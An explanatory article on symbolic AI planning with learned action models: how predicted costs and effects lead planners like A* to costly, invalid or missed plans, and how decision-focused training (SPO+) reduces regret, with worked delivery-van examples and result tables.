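# Planning with learned action models: how symbolic planners fail when costs and effects are predicted, and how to make their plans reliable

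## How symbolic planners work and where learned models enter

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a program can work out in advance a sequence of actions leading from a known starting situation to a goal. A symbolic planner searches over explicit descriptions of facts, such as "the van is at the depot", and of actions that change those facts. Researchers have applied such planners to delivery logistics, urban traffic, spacecraft orbits and robots. The search procedure is general, and everything specific to a domain comes from the action model, which describes when each action can be done, what it changes and what it costs.

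For most of the field's history, people wrote the action model by hand and planners treated it as exact. Increasingly, parts of it come from sources such as a neural network trained on past journeys or an online map service. Their predictions are sometimes wrong, and usually nobody knows by how much. Planning with learned action models is the study of how these errors affect plans and how to make plans reliable despite them.

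### States, actions and plans

A van has to get from a depot to a customer. It can take the highway, driving first to an interchange (predicted time 20 minutes) and then to the customer (25 minutes). Or it can use a ford, a shallow river crossing, driving first to the riverbank (15 minutes) and then through the water to the customer (22 minutes). A model trained on past trips predicts these times. It is a cost estimator, a procedure that returns a predicted cost for an action. A second learned model predicts whether the van gets across the river. It is an effect predictor, which returns the state expected after an action.

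A state is a complete list of the facts that hold at one moment, here the van's position and which roads are open. An action has preconditions, which must be true before it can be carried out. To drive along a road, the van must be at the start of the road and the road must be open. An action also has effects, which are the changes it makes. After driving, the van is at the far end of the road and no longer at the start. An action with all its objects filled in, such as driving van 1 from the depot to the riverbank, is a ground action. The goal is a condition on states, here that the van is at the customer's address.

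Weiss (2025), in *Graph Search and Automated Planning with Multiple Cost Estimators*, gives the standard definitions. A planning domain consists of a finite set of states S, a finite set of ground actions A, a transition function γ and a cost function c. The transition function γ(s, a) gives the state that results from doing action a in state s, and is defined only if the preconditions of a hold in s. A plan is a sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ in which each action is applicable in the state that the previous one produced, and the last state satisfies the goal. The plan's cost is the sum c(a₁) + … + c(aₙ), and an optimal plan has the lowest possible cost. These definitions assume that each action has exactly one outcome and that no sensing takes place during execution.

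This definition depends only on γ and c. If these come from a learned model, a sequence can meet the definition and still strand the van. We therefore reserve the term *valid plan* for a plan whose every action can be carried out in the real world and which ends at the goal.

### PDDL

Most planners read their action model in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, published it as the common notation for a planning competition, so that different planners could run on the same problems. They meant the language to express the "physics" of a domain and to leave out any advice on how to search. A PDDL task comes in two pieces. The domain description holds the actions, written with variables, and the problem description lists the objects, the initial facts and the goal, so that one domain can serve any number of problems. The van's driving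 action might look like this:

```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?v - van ?from ?to - place)
  :precondition (and (open ?from ?to) (at ?v ?from))
  :effect (and (at ?v ?to) (not (at ?v ?from))
               (increase (total-cost) (minutes ?from ?to))))
```

The names with question marks are variables. Any fact not listed in an action's effects stays the same. This keeps descriptions short, but it also means that if the modeller forgets an effect, the description implies that nothing changes.

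The last line uses numbers. *PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2003) gave the language a settled syntax for them, and added actions with durations and a metric for judging plans, such as the least energy consumed. The same start and goal can have entirely different best plans under different metrics. In an ordinary PDDL problem, someone has typed in the value of `minutes` for every road. A learned model predicts that value instead.

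### A* search and what its guarantee covers

Given the model, the planner has to find a plan, and the classic method for finding a cheapest one is A* (pronounced "A star"), which Hart, Nilsson and Raphael introduced in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (1968). The algorithm treats states as points in a graph and actions as the arcs between them. For each state n that it has reached it computes

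f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the cost of the cheapest path found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the cheapest remaining cost from n to the goal. This estimate is the heuristic. A* repeatedly takes the state with the lowest f and generates its successors, and it stops when the state it takes satisfies the goal. For a road map, Hart and colleagues suggested the airline distance as h, since no road can be shorter.

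For the van, suppose that covering the straight-line distance to the customer at top speed would take 20 minutes from the interchange and 18 from the riverbank. From the depot, the search computes f = 20 + 20 = 40 for the interchange and f = 15 + 18 = 33 for the riverbank. It takes the riverbank first and from there reaches the customer with f = 37 + 0 = 37. Since 37 is below 40, it takes the customer next and stops, returning the 37-minute route through the ford. The search never computed the cost of the second highway drive, because the highway route would need at least 40 minutes.

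Hart and colleagues proved that A* always returns a lowest-cost path if h never overestimates the remaining cost and every arc costs at least some fixed positive amount. The core of the proof is an argument by contradiction. Suppose A* stopped at the goal with a path that had a higher cost than necessary. Just before that, some state on a lowest-cost path was still waiting, with its g correct. Because h does not overestimate, the f of that state was no higher than the lowest total cost, and so lower than the f of the goal state. A* would therefore have taken the waiting state first.

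The "cost" in this proof is whatever number was given to the search for each arc. Suppose the crossing really takes 35 minutes instead of 22, so that the ford route takes 50. With the true times, the same search reaches the customer through the ford at 50, but the interchange is still in the queue at 40, so the search continues from there and returns the highway route at 45. With the predicted times, it returns the ford route. The algorithm worked correctly both times. It guarantees that no plan has a lower cost *according to the model*, and this guarantee extends to the real world only if the model is right.

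Errors can also enter through the heuristic h, which many planners derive automatically from the action model. If the predicted costs are too high, h can overestimate the real remaining cost even when it never overestimates the predicted one.

### How outside models entered planners

Learned models entered planners through a mechanism that researchers had built for other purposes. PDDL handles discrete facts and simple arithmetic well but is poor at geometry. *Semantic Attachments for Domain-Independent Planning Systems* (Dornhege, Eyerich and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of loading a truck. A planner that only adds up volumes will accept two cubes that each have half the volume of a cubic container, although the two cannot fit inside it together. Robot planning had the same problem on a larger scale. If the symbolic planner commits to a plan before a motion planner works out the movements,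 those movements may turn out to be impossible. Computing every possible movement in advance takes too much time and memory, and most of the results are irrelevant to the task.

Dornhege and colleagues let the planner call an external procedure during the search, but only when the result matters. The logician Richard Weyhrauch had coined the term "semantic attachment" for such a link in 1980, and a few planners for particular domains already used the idea. Dornhege and colleagues added it to PDDL in two forms. A condition checker tests whether a precondition holds, such as whether a package still fits, and an effect applicator computes new values after an action, such as the position of a robot's arm. With a packing procedure attached, their planner solved delivery problems of up to 4 trucks and 18 packages, the largest in about four minutes.

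A planner is sound if every plan it returns is correct, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Dornhege and colleagues argue that attachments preserve both properties provided that the procedures always finish, always return the same output for the same input, and always return the correct output. The third condition matters most for learned models, because a trained network can easily meet the first two but nobody can guarantee that its output is always correct. Even the packing procedure that Dornhege and colleagues used did not meet the third condition. It put the largest package in a corner and then filled the leftover spaces one by one, so it could reject a load that a better arrangement would fit. They note that completeness would require an exact packing method.

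Francès, Ramírez and colleagues (2017), in *Purely Declarative Action Representations are Overrated*, went further and hid the whole action description from the planner. Their planner is given the state variables and a way to test whether a state meets the goal. It calls three procedures to get the applicable actions, the next state and the cost. This is planning with a black-box model, which the planner can query but not inspect. The approach was attractive because many simulators already exist, including those for video games, whose behaviour is hard to describe in PDDL.

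Simulator-based planners can't use the best heuristics because they can't read the actions' effects. LAMA, one of the strongest planners of the preceding years, is guided by a simplified problem in which actions never undo anything, and constructing that problem requires reading the effects. Francès and colleagues relied on novelty instead. Their search favours states in which some fact, or some pair of facts, becomes true for the first time among states that have made similar progress. On 380 competition problems, with an hour for each, their best simulator-based planner solved 282 and LAMA solved 264. Results varied widely by domain. In a bartending domain, LAMA solved 19 of 20 problems and the simulator-based planner solved 9, while in a city-traffic domain LAMA solved 5 and the simulator-based planner solved 19.

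This is good evidence that a planner can work without reading the rules, but little evidence about how it performs when the rules are wrong. The simulators in the comparison reproduced the benchmark domains exactly, and every action had a cost of 1, so prediction error and plan cost played no part in the results. Running time per query also played no part, though it becomes a concern when the black box is a large model. *Efficient Black-Box Planning Using Macro-Actions with Focused Effects* (2020) later measured a planner's efficiency by how often it queries the simulator before it finds a plan.

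In *Position Paper: Online Modeling for Offline Planning*, Weiss and Kaminka (2022) attributed several of these difficulties to finishing the action model before planning starts. They argued that semantic attachments postpone the calculation but don't account for the procedure's running time or the uncertainty of its result. Simulators lack the structure that many heuristics depend on. Weiss and Kaminka proposed keeping preconditions and effects in declarative form and having the planner compute the numbers, especially costs, while it searches. Their formal definition of a planning problem adds a set Θ of estimators to the initial state, the goal and the actions. The planner may call these estimators during search, and each action may have several that differ in speed and accuracy.

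One of their arguments is that computing costs during planning can save time. Benchmark problems can have a million ground actions. If each cost requires a 100-millisecond query over the internet, filling in the model beforehand takes 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. A search often needs costs for only a small fraction of the actions, as when the van's search skipped the second highway drive. Computing costs during planning is faster overall when this saving exceeds the extra time the planner spends deciding what to query.

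In a companion paper, *Planning with Dynamically Estimated Action Costs* (2022), Weiss and Kaminka point out that the standard delivery benchmark bases the cost of a drive on the length of the road, whereas a commercial truck-routing firm reportedly also counts freight weight, driving time, emissions and insurance. Estimates of such costs are uncertain, so they have each estimator return a lower and an upper bound on the true cost, which lets the planner track the uncertainty of a whole plan. The method assumes that the true cost lies between the bounds, but a learned model doesn't guarantee this by itself.

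Their proposal relied on people to specify preconditions and effects, but more recent systems learn these too. *PSALM-V* (2025) has a language model infer them from attempted actions and error messages, then passes the result to a conventional planner. *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* (Reiter, Gebler and Geffner, 2026) trains a neural network to recover readable action descriptions from recorded sequences of states.

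### Three ways a wrong model hurts

Once predictions stand in for facts, the van's planner can fail in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

*The plan costs more than predicted.* The planner picks the ford at a predicted 37 minutes, and the trip takes 50. The highway would have taken 45, as predicted. The usual measure of this loss is regret, which is the true cost of the plan chosen with predicted costs minus the true cost of the best plan. The regret here is 50 − 45 = 5 minutes, or 11% of the best plan's cost. Regret differs from prediction error, which was 13 minutes for the ford. If a traffic jam had stretched the highway trip to 55 minutes, the prediction error for the ford would have been the same, but the regret would have been zero because the ford would have been the better choice. A dispatcher can find the prediction error from the trip log but not the regret, since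 no van drove the highway that day.

*The plan is invalid.* The effect predictor predicts that the van will reach the far bank, but the river is too high to cross. Regret is undefined here because the plan never reaches the goal and so has no total cost to compare. If the van turns round at the water's edge and the road back takes as long as the road out, the customer waits 15 + 15 + 45 = 75 minutes. If the driver tries to cross, he or she could lose the van. In a longer plan, the error also affects every later action, because the planner chose those actions for a state that never came about.

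A model can agree with all of its data and still produce such plans. *STRIPS-WM* (2026) learns preconditions and effects from images. In a simulated table-setting task, the learned model reproduced every observed transition exactly, but its plans succeeded less often as they grew longer. The model also allowed some actions in states where the data contained no example of them. Some of these extra permissions may be harmless, but a planner can use any of them, including those that fail in reality.

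*A good plan is missed.* Suppose that the river is low and the crossing would take the predicted 22 minutes, but the effect predictor wrongly predicts that the ford is impassable. The planner sends the van by highway and the trip takes 45 minutes instead of 37, a regret of 8 minutes, or 22%. If roadworks have also closed the highway, the planner reports that no plan exists, and the customer gets no delivery even though the ford was usable. This failure is the hardest of the three to notice because the planner never sends a van along a road that the model wrongly treats as closed, so no trip produces the observation that would correct the model. Late arrivals and vans stuck at the riverbank, by contrast, show up in the records and can become training data.

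## Deciding which parts of the action model to learn

Which of these failures can occur depends on which parts of the action model are learned from data. In order of increasing risk, a builder can learn only the costs and write the preconditions and effects by hand, learn the preconditions and effects as readable symbolic rules, or predict the next state with an opaque model. A builder can choose differently for different parts of the domain. For the van, a person can write the rule for driving and use a learned model only to predict whether the ford is passable.

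### Hand-written models and their limits

Writing the whole action model by hand looks like the safest choice, because there is no trained model to make errors. People who know the domain write down every rule and cost, and colleagues check them. This is probably the right choice for a warehouse with six kinds of action and fixed distances.

But hand-written models also contain mistakes, which can cause the same three failures as a bad learned model. Bercher, Sreedharan and Vallati say in *A Survey on Model Repair in AI Planning* that writing a model is tedious and error-prone even for planning experts. Katz, Moshkovich and Karpas (2017) report in *Lifting Delete Relaxation Heuristics To Successor Generator Planning* that many programmers without a planning background cannot see why PDDL needs an action move(A, X, Y), with the starting place X, when move(A, Y) seems to be enough. The action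 needs X so that it can delete the fact that A is at X. Otherwise, A would be at both X and Y after the move.

Some quantities can't be written down accurately in advance. Travel time depends on the hour, so a city with 1,000 roads would need 168,000 entries to cover every hour of the week, and a burst water main would make some of them wrong. Weiss and Kaminka use driving time as an example of a number that has to come from an outside source such as an online map. A modeller could avoid learning by dividing the length of each road by its speed limit, but the result would still be a prediction with errors, and probably a worse one than a model trained on past trips would give.

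### Learning only the costs

If the hand-written rules are right, a wrong cost cannot make a plan invalid, because only the transition function γ determines whether the actions are applicable and reach the goal. A planner with a bad travel-time model may send a van on a slow route, but the van will still reach its destination.

The only remaining failure is a plan that costs more than necessary. If a predicted cost is too high, the planner may reject the best route, but that route stays in the model, and a complete planner will return it if every other route is closed.

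This protection no longer holds when a predicted number has to stay within a limit. Katz and colleagues describe a car pool domain in which each commuter must reach work by a set time. If the model predicts 25 minutes for a drive that takes 40, the commuter arrives late and the plan fails. The same problem arises with limits on fuel, battery charge and spending. A builder who wants to learn only costs should therefore check the rules for every predicted number in a precondition or a goal, and treat it as cautiously as a learned precondition.

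Learning only the costs limits the search very little, because the planner can still derive heuristics from the written preconditions and effects. This is one reason Weiss and Kaminka favour this division. The heuristic needs a cost for every action it covers, including actions for which the planner has not yet requested an estimate. A lower bound that is quick to compute, such as the length of the road divided by the van's top speed, is enough.

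### Learning preconditions and effects as symbolic rules

When γ is learned from data, the planner can produce invalid plans and miss good ones. Suppose a learner has to recover the rule for driving a van. If it leaves out the precondition that the road is open, the planner will route vans along closed roads. If it adds a precondition that happened to hold in all the training trips, such as daylight, the planner will find no plans for night deliveries. Errors in the effects can also cause both problems. If the learner omits the effect that the van is no longer at its starting place, the planner can load packages onto the van there after it has left. If it omits the effect that the van arrives at its destination, the planner will find no plan that reaches the customer.

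Reiter and colleagues count the two kinds of error separately. For 1,500 test states in each domain, they compare the next states that the learned rules allow with those that the true rules allow. They count next states that only the learned rules allow, which the planner might wrongly rely on, and next states that only the true rules allow, which are options the planner misses.

The number of errors in a learned model is a poor guide to how much they harm planning. Stern, Lamanna and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Planning Model-Learning Algorithms*, point out that one missing effect can make many problems unsolvable, whereas a model full of superfluous preconditions may work well because those conditions nearly always hold. They give the example of a rule for unloading a package from a truck at a location. The true preconditions are that the truck is at the location and the package is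 in the truck. The learned rule instead requires both the truck and the package to be at the location. Half its preconditions and all its effects are correct, but it only lets a truck unload packages that are already at the location, so the truck can never deliver anything.

Learners can recover the exact rules from suitable data. *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States* (2025) learned them from recordings that named, on average, only half of the objects involved in each action. But the researchers chose recordings long enough and training problems large enough for the output to be correct, and with shorter recordings or smaller problems it was not. They had the true rules to compare against. A builder who is learning rules that nobody has written down can't use that comparison to check whether there is enough data.

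Symbolic rules have the great advantage that people can read and correct them. *Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces* (2026) turns sequences of images into ordinary PDDL actions for loading trucks and flying aeroplanes, which an engineer can read line by line. The form of the rules also limits the errors. A rule changes only the facts it lists, and it treats every road alike, so a mistake recurs until someone notices it. Repair methods can then help. Bercher and colleagues, for instance, suggest requiring the repaired model to reject any action sequence that failed in the real world. Safe action models avoid invalid plans from the start by allowing an action only where its outcome is known, but they miss some good plans as a result.

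The planner can compute its usual heuristics from learned rules, just as it does from hand-written ones, but planning may be slow. Stern and colleagues note that a learner may split one action into many copies with different preconditions. Such a model can predict well and still slow the planner down, because the search has more actions to try in every state. Even so, learned rules can be good enough for practical use, including in domains with numbers. In *Online Learning of Numeric Action Models for Planning*, Mordoch, Benyamin and colleagues (2026) found that their learned models let a planner solve most problems in the domains they tested.

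### Letting an opaque predictor produce the next state

An opaque effect predictor has no readable rules, but it can capture behaviour that is hard to express in PDDL, such as the way a load shifts in a moving truck. If it also predicts costs, it can produce all three failures. Its errors have no fixed form. It may be right about a road one day and wrong the next because an unrelated fact in the state has changed, or it may predict that an action moves a second van when the action has no effect on that van.

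Search also becomes harder, because most general-purpose heuristics start from written preconditions and effects. In the simplified problem that guides LAMA, a van that has driven to the interchange still counts as being at the depot, so it never has to drive back. To set up this easier problem, the planner needs a list of the facts each action requires and adds, but a black box only returns the result for one complete state at a time. Francès and colleagues list other techniques that fail for the same reason, including landmarks, which are facts every plan must make true at some point, and the translation of planning problems into logical formulas.

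The planner can then only compare states with one another and with the goal. The simplest heuristic of this kind is goal counting, which counts the goal conditions not yet satisfied. For a van with one delivery address, the count is 1 everywhere except at the address, so it doesn't guide the search. The novelty-based planners of Francès and colleagues use more information but still count goals, and they struggle when individual goals are hard to reach or when goals interfere with each other.

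In *Efficient Black-Box Planning Using Macro-Actions with Focused Effects*, Allen, Katz and colleagues tested when goal counting works. They simulated a suitcase lock with ten dials of two positions each, and varied how many dials an action turned. When each action turned one dial, the correlation between the goal count and the true distance to the solution was 1.00. It fell to 0.20 when actions turned an average of two dials, and to 0.11 with an average of three. Goal counting is therefore informative only when each action changes very little.

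### Adding a partial hand-written model

Rules written for the part of the domain that people understand can give the search some direction. *Scaling up ML-based Black-box Planning with Partial STRIPS Models* (Greco, Torralba and colleagues, 2022) uses such rules in STRIPS, the basic form of preconditions and effects on which PDDL builds. The black box still produces every next state. The planner translates each state into the facts of the partial model and computes an ordinary heuristic in that model. It keeps two queues of states, one ordered by this heuristic and one by a neural network trained to estimate the distance to the goal, and alternates between them.

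In their logistics domain, trucks carry packages within cities and aeroplanes carry them between cities. The partial model covered only the aeroplanes, and on its own it solved none of the 50 problems, because its estimate drops to zero once every package is in the right city, even if some are at the wrong place within it. A neural heuristic trained only on deliveries within one city solved 5, and the two together solved 17. In a woodworking domain with deliveries, a partial model of the workshop solved 19 problems, a neural heuristic 16, and the combination 36.

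Greco and colleagues limited each search to 10,000 expansions and did not count simulator queries. An expansion generates all the successors of a state, so it takes one query for each applicable action. In some cases the partial model cut the number of expansions by several orders of magnitude. Of 28 combinations of partial model and neural guidance, two solved fewer problems than the neural guidance alone. With a complete model, an ordinary heuristic solved all 50 problems in each domain, so a partial model often recovers only some of the performance lost by not having a complete one.

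Mistakes in the partial model are fairly harmless. Katz and colleagues, who built a similar system, observe that such mistakes make the heuristic less accurate but never affect the correctness of the returned plan, because the black box still determines what each action does. If the partial model keeps the true actions and only leaves out some facts, a heuristic that never overestimates costs in the partial model never overestimates them in the full problem either, so A* still guarantees an optimal plan. When the black box is a learned predictor, though, a plan is correct only according to its predictions. The partial model speeds up planning but does not change the risk of invalid plans.

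### Macro-actions that change few variables

Allen and colleagues instead changed the actions so that goal counting would work better. They added macro-actions, which are fixed sequences of actions that the planner treats as one. A single turn of a Rubik's cube changes 20 of the 48 variables in their simulator, but some longer sequences exchange a few pieces and leave the rest unchanged. To find such sequences, their program starts from a random state, tries many sequences, and keeps those that leave the fewest variables changed at the end. The planner uses them alongside the original actions.

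They generated 100 problems per domain and counted simulator queries. The learning queries in the last column are a one-off expense for each domain.

| Domain | Average queries per problem without macros | With macros | Problems solved, without and with | Queries for learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 78,434 | 6,359 | 78%, 100% | 100,000 |
| 15-puzzle | 30,841 | 4,952 | 100%, 100% | 32,000 |
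| Gripper | 7,315 | 6,277 | 100%, 100% | 5,000 |
| Depot | 58,276 | 55,132 | 74%, 60% | 50,000 |
| Rubik's cube | over 2,000,000 | 171,331 | 0%, 100% | 1,000,000 |

On the 15-puzzle, learning had saved more work than it required by the second problem. In Gripper, where a robot carries balls between rooms, this took until the fifth. In Depot, the macros hurt performance. Random action sequences as long as the macros more than doubled the number of queries on the 15-puzzle, so the benefit comes from the macros' small effects, not their length.

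These savings would shrink with a learned predictor. Allen and colleagues built the macros into an exact simulator and counted each as a single query. A predictor trained on single actions has to run once for every action in the macro, and each run takes the previous output as its input, including any errors. The plans were also long, averaging 378 moves for Rubik's cube compared with about 60 for human speed-solvers, and every extra move requires another prediction that can be wrong.

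A newer remedy applies when the black box is a program with source code. In *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics*, Tuisov, Vernik and Shleyfman (2025) gave a language model the code that generates next states and had it write a heuristic. Search solved 34 of 360 competition problems with numeric variables without a heuristic, 217 with the best single standard heuristic, and 247 with the best set-up using generated heuristics. The method is unlikely to carry over to a neural predictor, because the predictor's code consists of arithmetic on trained weights and contains nothing recognisable about roads or vans.

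### Comparing the choices

A sensible default is to write the rules by hand and learn the costs, learning more only where nobody can write an adequate rule. Where people can state the relevant facts but not the rules that connect them, symbolic learning keeps the learned rules readable. An opaque predictor makes sense where neither method works, preferably with hand-written rules around it.

| What comes from learning | Possible failures | Loss to the search | Check needed |
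|---|---|---|---|
| Costs only | Plan costs more than necessary; invalid only if a predicted number must stay within a limit | Little | Compare the true cost of chosen plans with that of the best plans on test problems |
| Preconditions and effects as symbolic rules | Invalid plan; good plan missed | Little, unless the rules are numerous or complex | Read the rules; carry out plans on test problems, including problems known to have a solution |
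| Next state from an opaque predictor | Invalid plan; good plan missed; excess cost if it also predicts costs | Most general-purpose heuristics | Compare predicted with observed states; test each plan against an independent model or simulator, and monitor its execution |

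## Training and judging predicted costs by the plans they produce

A builder who writes the rules by hand and learns only the costs must still choose what training should minimise. The usual choice is prediction error, often the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and true costs. But the planner uses costs only to compare plans, and a model that predicts each cost more accurately than another model does can still rank the plans wrongly.

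### Why a more accurate model can give a worse plan

Suppose again that the ford crossing really takes 35 minutes, and that two models predict the times as follows.

| | True minutes | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot to interchange | 20 | 23 | 30 |
| Interchange to customer | 25 | 27 | 35 |
| Depot to riverbank | 15 | 14 | 25 |
| Riverbank to customer | 35 | 33 | 45 |
| Highway route | 45 | 50 | 65 |
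| Ford route | 50 | 47 | 70 |
| Average error per drive | | 2 | 10 |

Model A is much more accurate, but it overestimates the time by highway and underestimates the time by the ford, so the planner chooses the ford and the van loses 5 minutes. Model B overestimates every drive by 10 minutes. Each route has two drives, so both totals rise by 20 minutes and the planner still chooses the highway.

A prediction error affects the outcome only if it changes which plan looks fastest, and correcting a single prediction can make the outcome worse. Changing Model B's prediction for the crossing from 45 minutes to the true 35 lowers its average error to 7.5 minutes. But the ford route then appears to take 60 minutes and the highway 65, so the planner switches to the ford route, which is actually slower.

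Mandi, Foschini and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Focused Learning to Predict Action Costs for Planning*, express regret in a form that a training program can compute. They list the true costs of all ground actions in a vector C and the predicted costs in a vector Ĉ. Another vector, π, records how many times a plan uses each action. The plan's true cost is then C·π, which multiplies each action's cost by its count and adds up the results. If π\*(C) stands for the counts of a cheapest plan under the costs C, then

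regret(Ĉ, C) = C·π\*(Ĉ) − C·π\*(C).

Both terms use the true costs, and the predictions determine only which plan appears in the first term. Mandi and colleagues report regret as a percentage of the best plan's cost, averaged over the test instances.

### Training for low regret

Decision-focused learning trains a predictor to reduce regret instead of prediction error. Researchers had already used it for problems such as choosing investments, and Mandi and colleagues were the first to apply it to action costs in automated planning.

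Regret is difficult to train on directly because most predictors learn by gradient descent. The training program calculates how a small change in each of the model's parameters would change the loss, which is the number that training is meant to reduce, and then moves every parameter in the direction that lowers it. With the earlier prediction of 22 minutes for the 35-minute crossing, the regret is 5 minutes. At 23 minutes the planner still chooses the ford, so the regret is still 5. The regret doesn't change until the prediction reaches 30, where the two routes tie at 45 minutes, and above 30 it is zero. Its gradient is therefore zero everywhere except at 30, where it doesn't exist, so the program has no direction in which to move the parameters.

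Mandi and colleagues therefore minimise a substitute called SPO+, which Adam Elmachtoub and Paul Grigas had devised for other optimisation problems. It uses an altered cost vector D = 2Ĉ − C, in which every prediction error is twice its real size. The loss can then take the form

SPO+(Ĉ, C) = D·π\*(C) − D·π\*(D).

This is how much more the truly best plan costs than the cheapest plan under D, the costs with all prediction errors doubled. It is never smaller than the regret, and it changes gradually as the predictions change. Its slope is 2(π\*(C) − π\*(D)). A training step moves against the slope, so it lowers the predicted costs of actions in the truly best plan and raises those of actions in the cheapest plan under D.

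For the van, doubling the error turns the predicted 22 minutes for the crossing into 9. Under D the highway takes 45 minutes and the ford route 24, so the loss is 21. If each training step moves each of the four predictions by one minute, then after three steps the predictions are 17 and 22 minutes for the highway drives and 18 and 25 for the ford drives. The highway is now predicted to be faster, at 39 minutes against 43. It is also faster under D, at 33 against 36, so the loss is zero and training stops. In real training, the steps change the model's parameters, which many drives share, so the predictions don't move this independently.

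The average error per drive has meanwhile risen from 3.25 to 4.75 minutes, and the predicted time for the highway trip is 6 minutes too short. These predictions are good for choosing a route but bad for promising the customer an arrival time or checking a deadline. A builder who also needs accurate times should train a separate model for them.

### Negative predicted costs

Planners assume that no action has a negative cost. If a van's round trip had a negative total cost, repeating it would keep lowering the plan's cost. But decision-focused training produces negative costs in two ways.

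The predictor may return negative costs even if every cost in the training data is positive. An appendix to *Decision-Focused Learning to Predict Action Costs for Planning* gives the example of a true cost of 2x² − 4x + 3, where x is an input to the model. This cost is never below 1, but a straight line fitted to it might be 10x − 15, which is negative for every x below 1.5. The vector D also has a negative entry wherever a prediction is less than half the true cost. For example, predicting 15 minutes for the 35-minute crossing gives 2 × 15 − 35 = −5.

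Mandi and colleagues tried two ways to remove negative predicted costs. One sets every negative cost to zero, so actions with predicted costs of −1 and −20 both get zero and the planner can't use the difference between them. The other adds the absolute value of the most negative cost to every cost in the vector, which preserves the differences between actions.

Both repairs happen outside the gradient calculation, so training does not discourage predictions that need repair. Mandi and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the loss for each action whose predicted cost is less than half its true cost. The penalty is the true cost minus twice the predicted cost, and it pushes the prediction up.

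Adding a constant to every action's predicted cost is harmless only when all plans have the same number of actions. Mandi and colleagues checked this repair on a 5 × 5 grid where an agent travels from the bottom left corner to the top right, moving only up or right. Every route has eight moves, so the constant raises all totals equally and can't change their ranking. Regret measured with this repair differed from the exact value by at most 0.02 percentage points, compared with up to 14.68 points when negative costs were set to zero.

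Elsewhere, the constant penalizes longer plans. Suppose one route has two drives, each predicted to take 4 minutes, and another has three drives, each predicted to take 2. The three-drive route is faster, at 6 minutes against 8. If the model predicts −5 minutes for a road that neither route uses, the repair adds 5 minutes to every drive. The three-drive route then totals 21 minutes and the two-drive route 18, so the planner chooses the two-drive route instead.

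This matters for the paper's main results, because Mandi and colleagues also used the constant to measure regret in domains where plans differ in length. A model without the penalty probably predicts more negative costs, so the repair distorts its plans more. Part of the reported advantage may come from avoiding this distortion. It would be useful to compare against an ordinary model that predicts the logarithm of each cost, since its costs would always be positive.

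### What the planning experiments found

Besides the grid, the experiments used a Transport domain, in which trucks deliver packages, and a Rovers domain, in which Mars rovers collect samples and pictures. The costs were synthetic. For each instance, a program drew five random features, raised a weighted sum of them (plus a constant) to the fourth power, and multiplied the result by random noise. The predictor was linear, so it could not reproduce this relationship no matter how much data it had. Within each task, the map, start and goal stayed the same and only the costs varied. The results therefore don't show whether a predictor trained on one delivery task helps with another.

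The table gives the average percentage regret on 400 test instances over five training runs, for five of the nine smaller tasks.

| Task | Ordinary training (squared error) | SPO+, negatives set to zero | SPO+, constant added | Set to zero, with penalty | Constant, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 grid | 12.55 | 39.76 | 9.63 | 9.16 | 9.41 |
| Transport, two packages (a) | 7.74 | 10.99 | 7.72 | 5.33 | 5.07 |
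| Transport, two packages (b) | 8.59 | 14.15 | 9.19 | 6.75 | 6.86 |
| Rovers 1 | 4.18 | 7.16 | 5.35 | 3.94 | 4.02 |
| Rovers 3 | 1.45 | 2.21 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.21 |

With the penalty, both repairs beat ordinary training on all nine tasks and performed about equally well. Some gains were tiny. On Rovers 1, for example, adding the constant with the penalty lowered regret by 0.16 points, and the standard deviation between training runs was 0.10.

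The method is slow because every training step has to solve planning problems. On larger tasks, Mandi and colleagues tried to save time by storing the best plans for the training instances. Their program calls the planner for only 20% of instances and stores the new plans too. For the rest, it picks the stored plan with the lowest total cost under the current action costs. This works because every instance of a task has the same start and goal, so any stored plan solves it. A delivery firm with new addresses every day could not reuse plans so easily.

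| Larger task | Ordinary training: regret, time | SPO+ with optimal plans | SPO+ with 20% caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport, 3 packages, 1 truck | 5.84 ± 0.26%, 350 s | 4.19 ± 0.40%, 4,800 s | 4.70 ± 0.52%, 1,050 s |
| Transport, 2 packages, 2 trucks | 14.15 ± 0.00%, 350 s | 11.40 ± 0.89%, 9,050 s | 11.07 ± 1.31%, 1,550 s |
| Transport, 1 package, larger map | 12.99 ± 0.17%, 100 s | 12.16 ± 0.80%, 3,650 s | 12.07 ± 1.10%, 800 s |
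| Rovers 4 | 2.69 ± 0.05%, 250 s | 2.30 ± 0.15%, 9,300 s | 2.29 ± 0.22%, 2,000 s |
| Rovers 5 | 2.92 ± 0.09%, 300 s | 2.91 ± 0.25%, 10,300 s | 2.92 ± 0.38%, 2,300 s |

On the first task, caching cut training time by 78% and kept about two thirds of the gain. The gains on the larger map and on Rovers 5 were within the noise, and each of these tasks had only 25 test instances. Calling the planner for only 10% of instances gave no better regret than ordinary training on four of the five tasks. Planners that needed less computation were also poor substitutes. One that guaranteed plans at no more than twice the optimal cost beat ordinary training on two tasks, and one with no guarantee beat it on one.

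The linear predictor also favoured decision-focused learning. A model of the wrong form has to make errors somewhere, and training for decisions moves them to where they affect decisions less. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) shows that decision-focused training gives lower regret when the model cannot represent the true relationship, but that ordinary fitting can do better when the model is nearly right. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, 2023) finds that ordinary fitting does better when the model has the right form and there is enough data. It makes sense to try better inputs and a more flexible predictor first, and to consider decision-focused training if substantial regret remains.

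Newer methods need less solving. *Scalable Decision Focused Learning via Online Trainable Surrogates* (2025) trains a second model to estimate regret, which cuts training time and solver calls. *PolyStepOR* (Nguyen, Gust and Le, 2026) needs no optimal plans in the training data. It makes small changes to the predictor's parameters, measures the true cost of the resulting decisions, and favours the changes that lower it.

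### Learning costs from example plans

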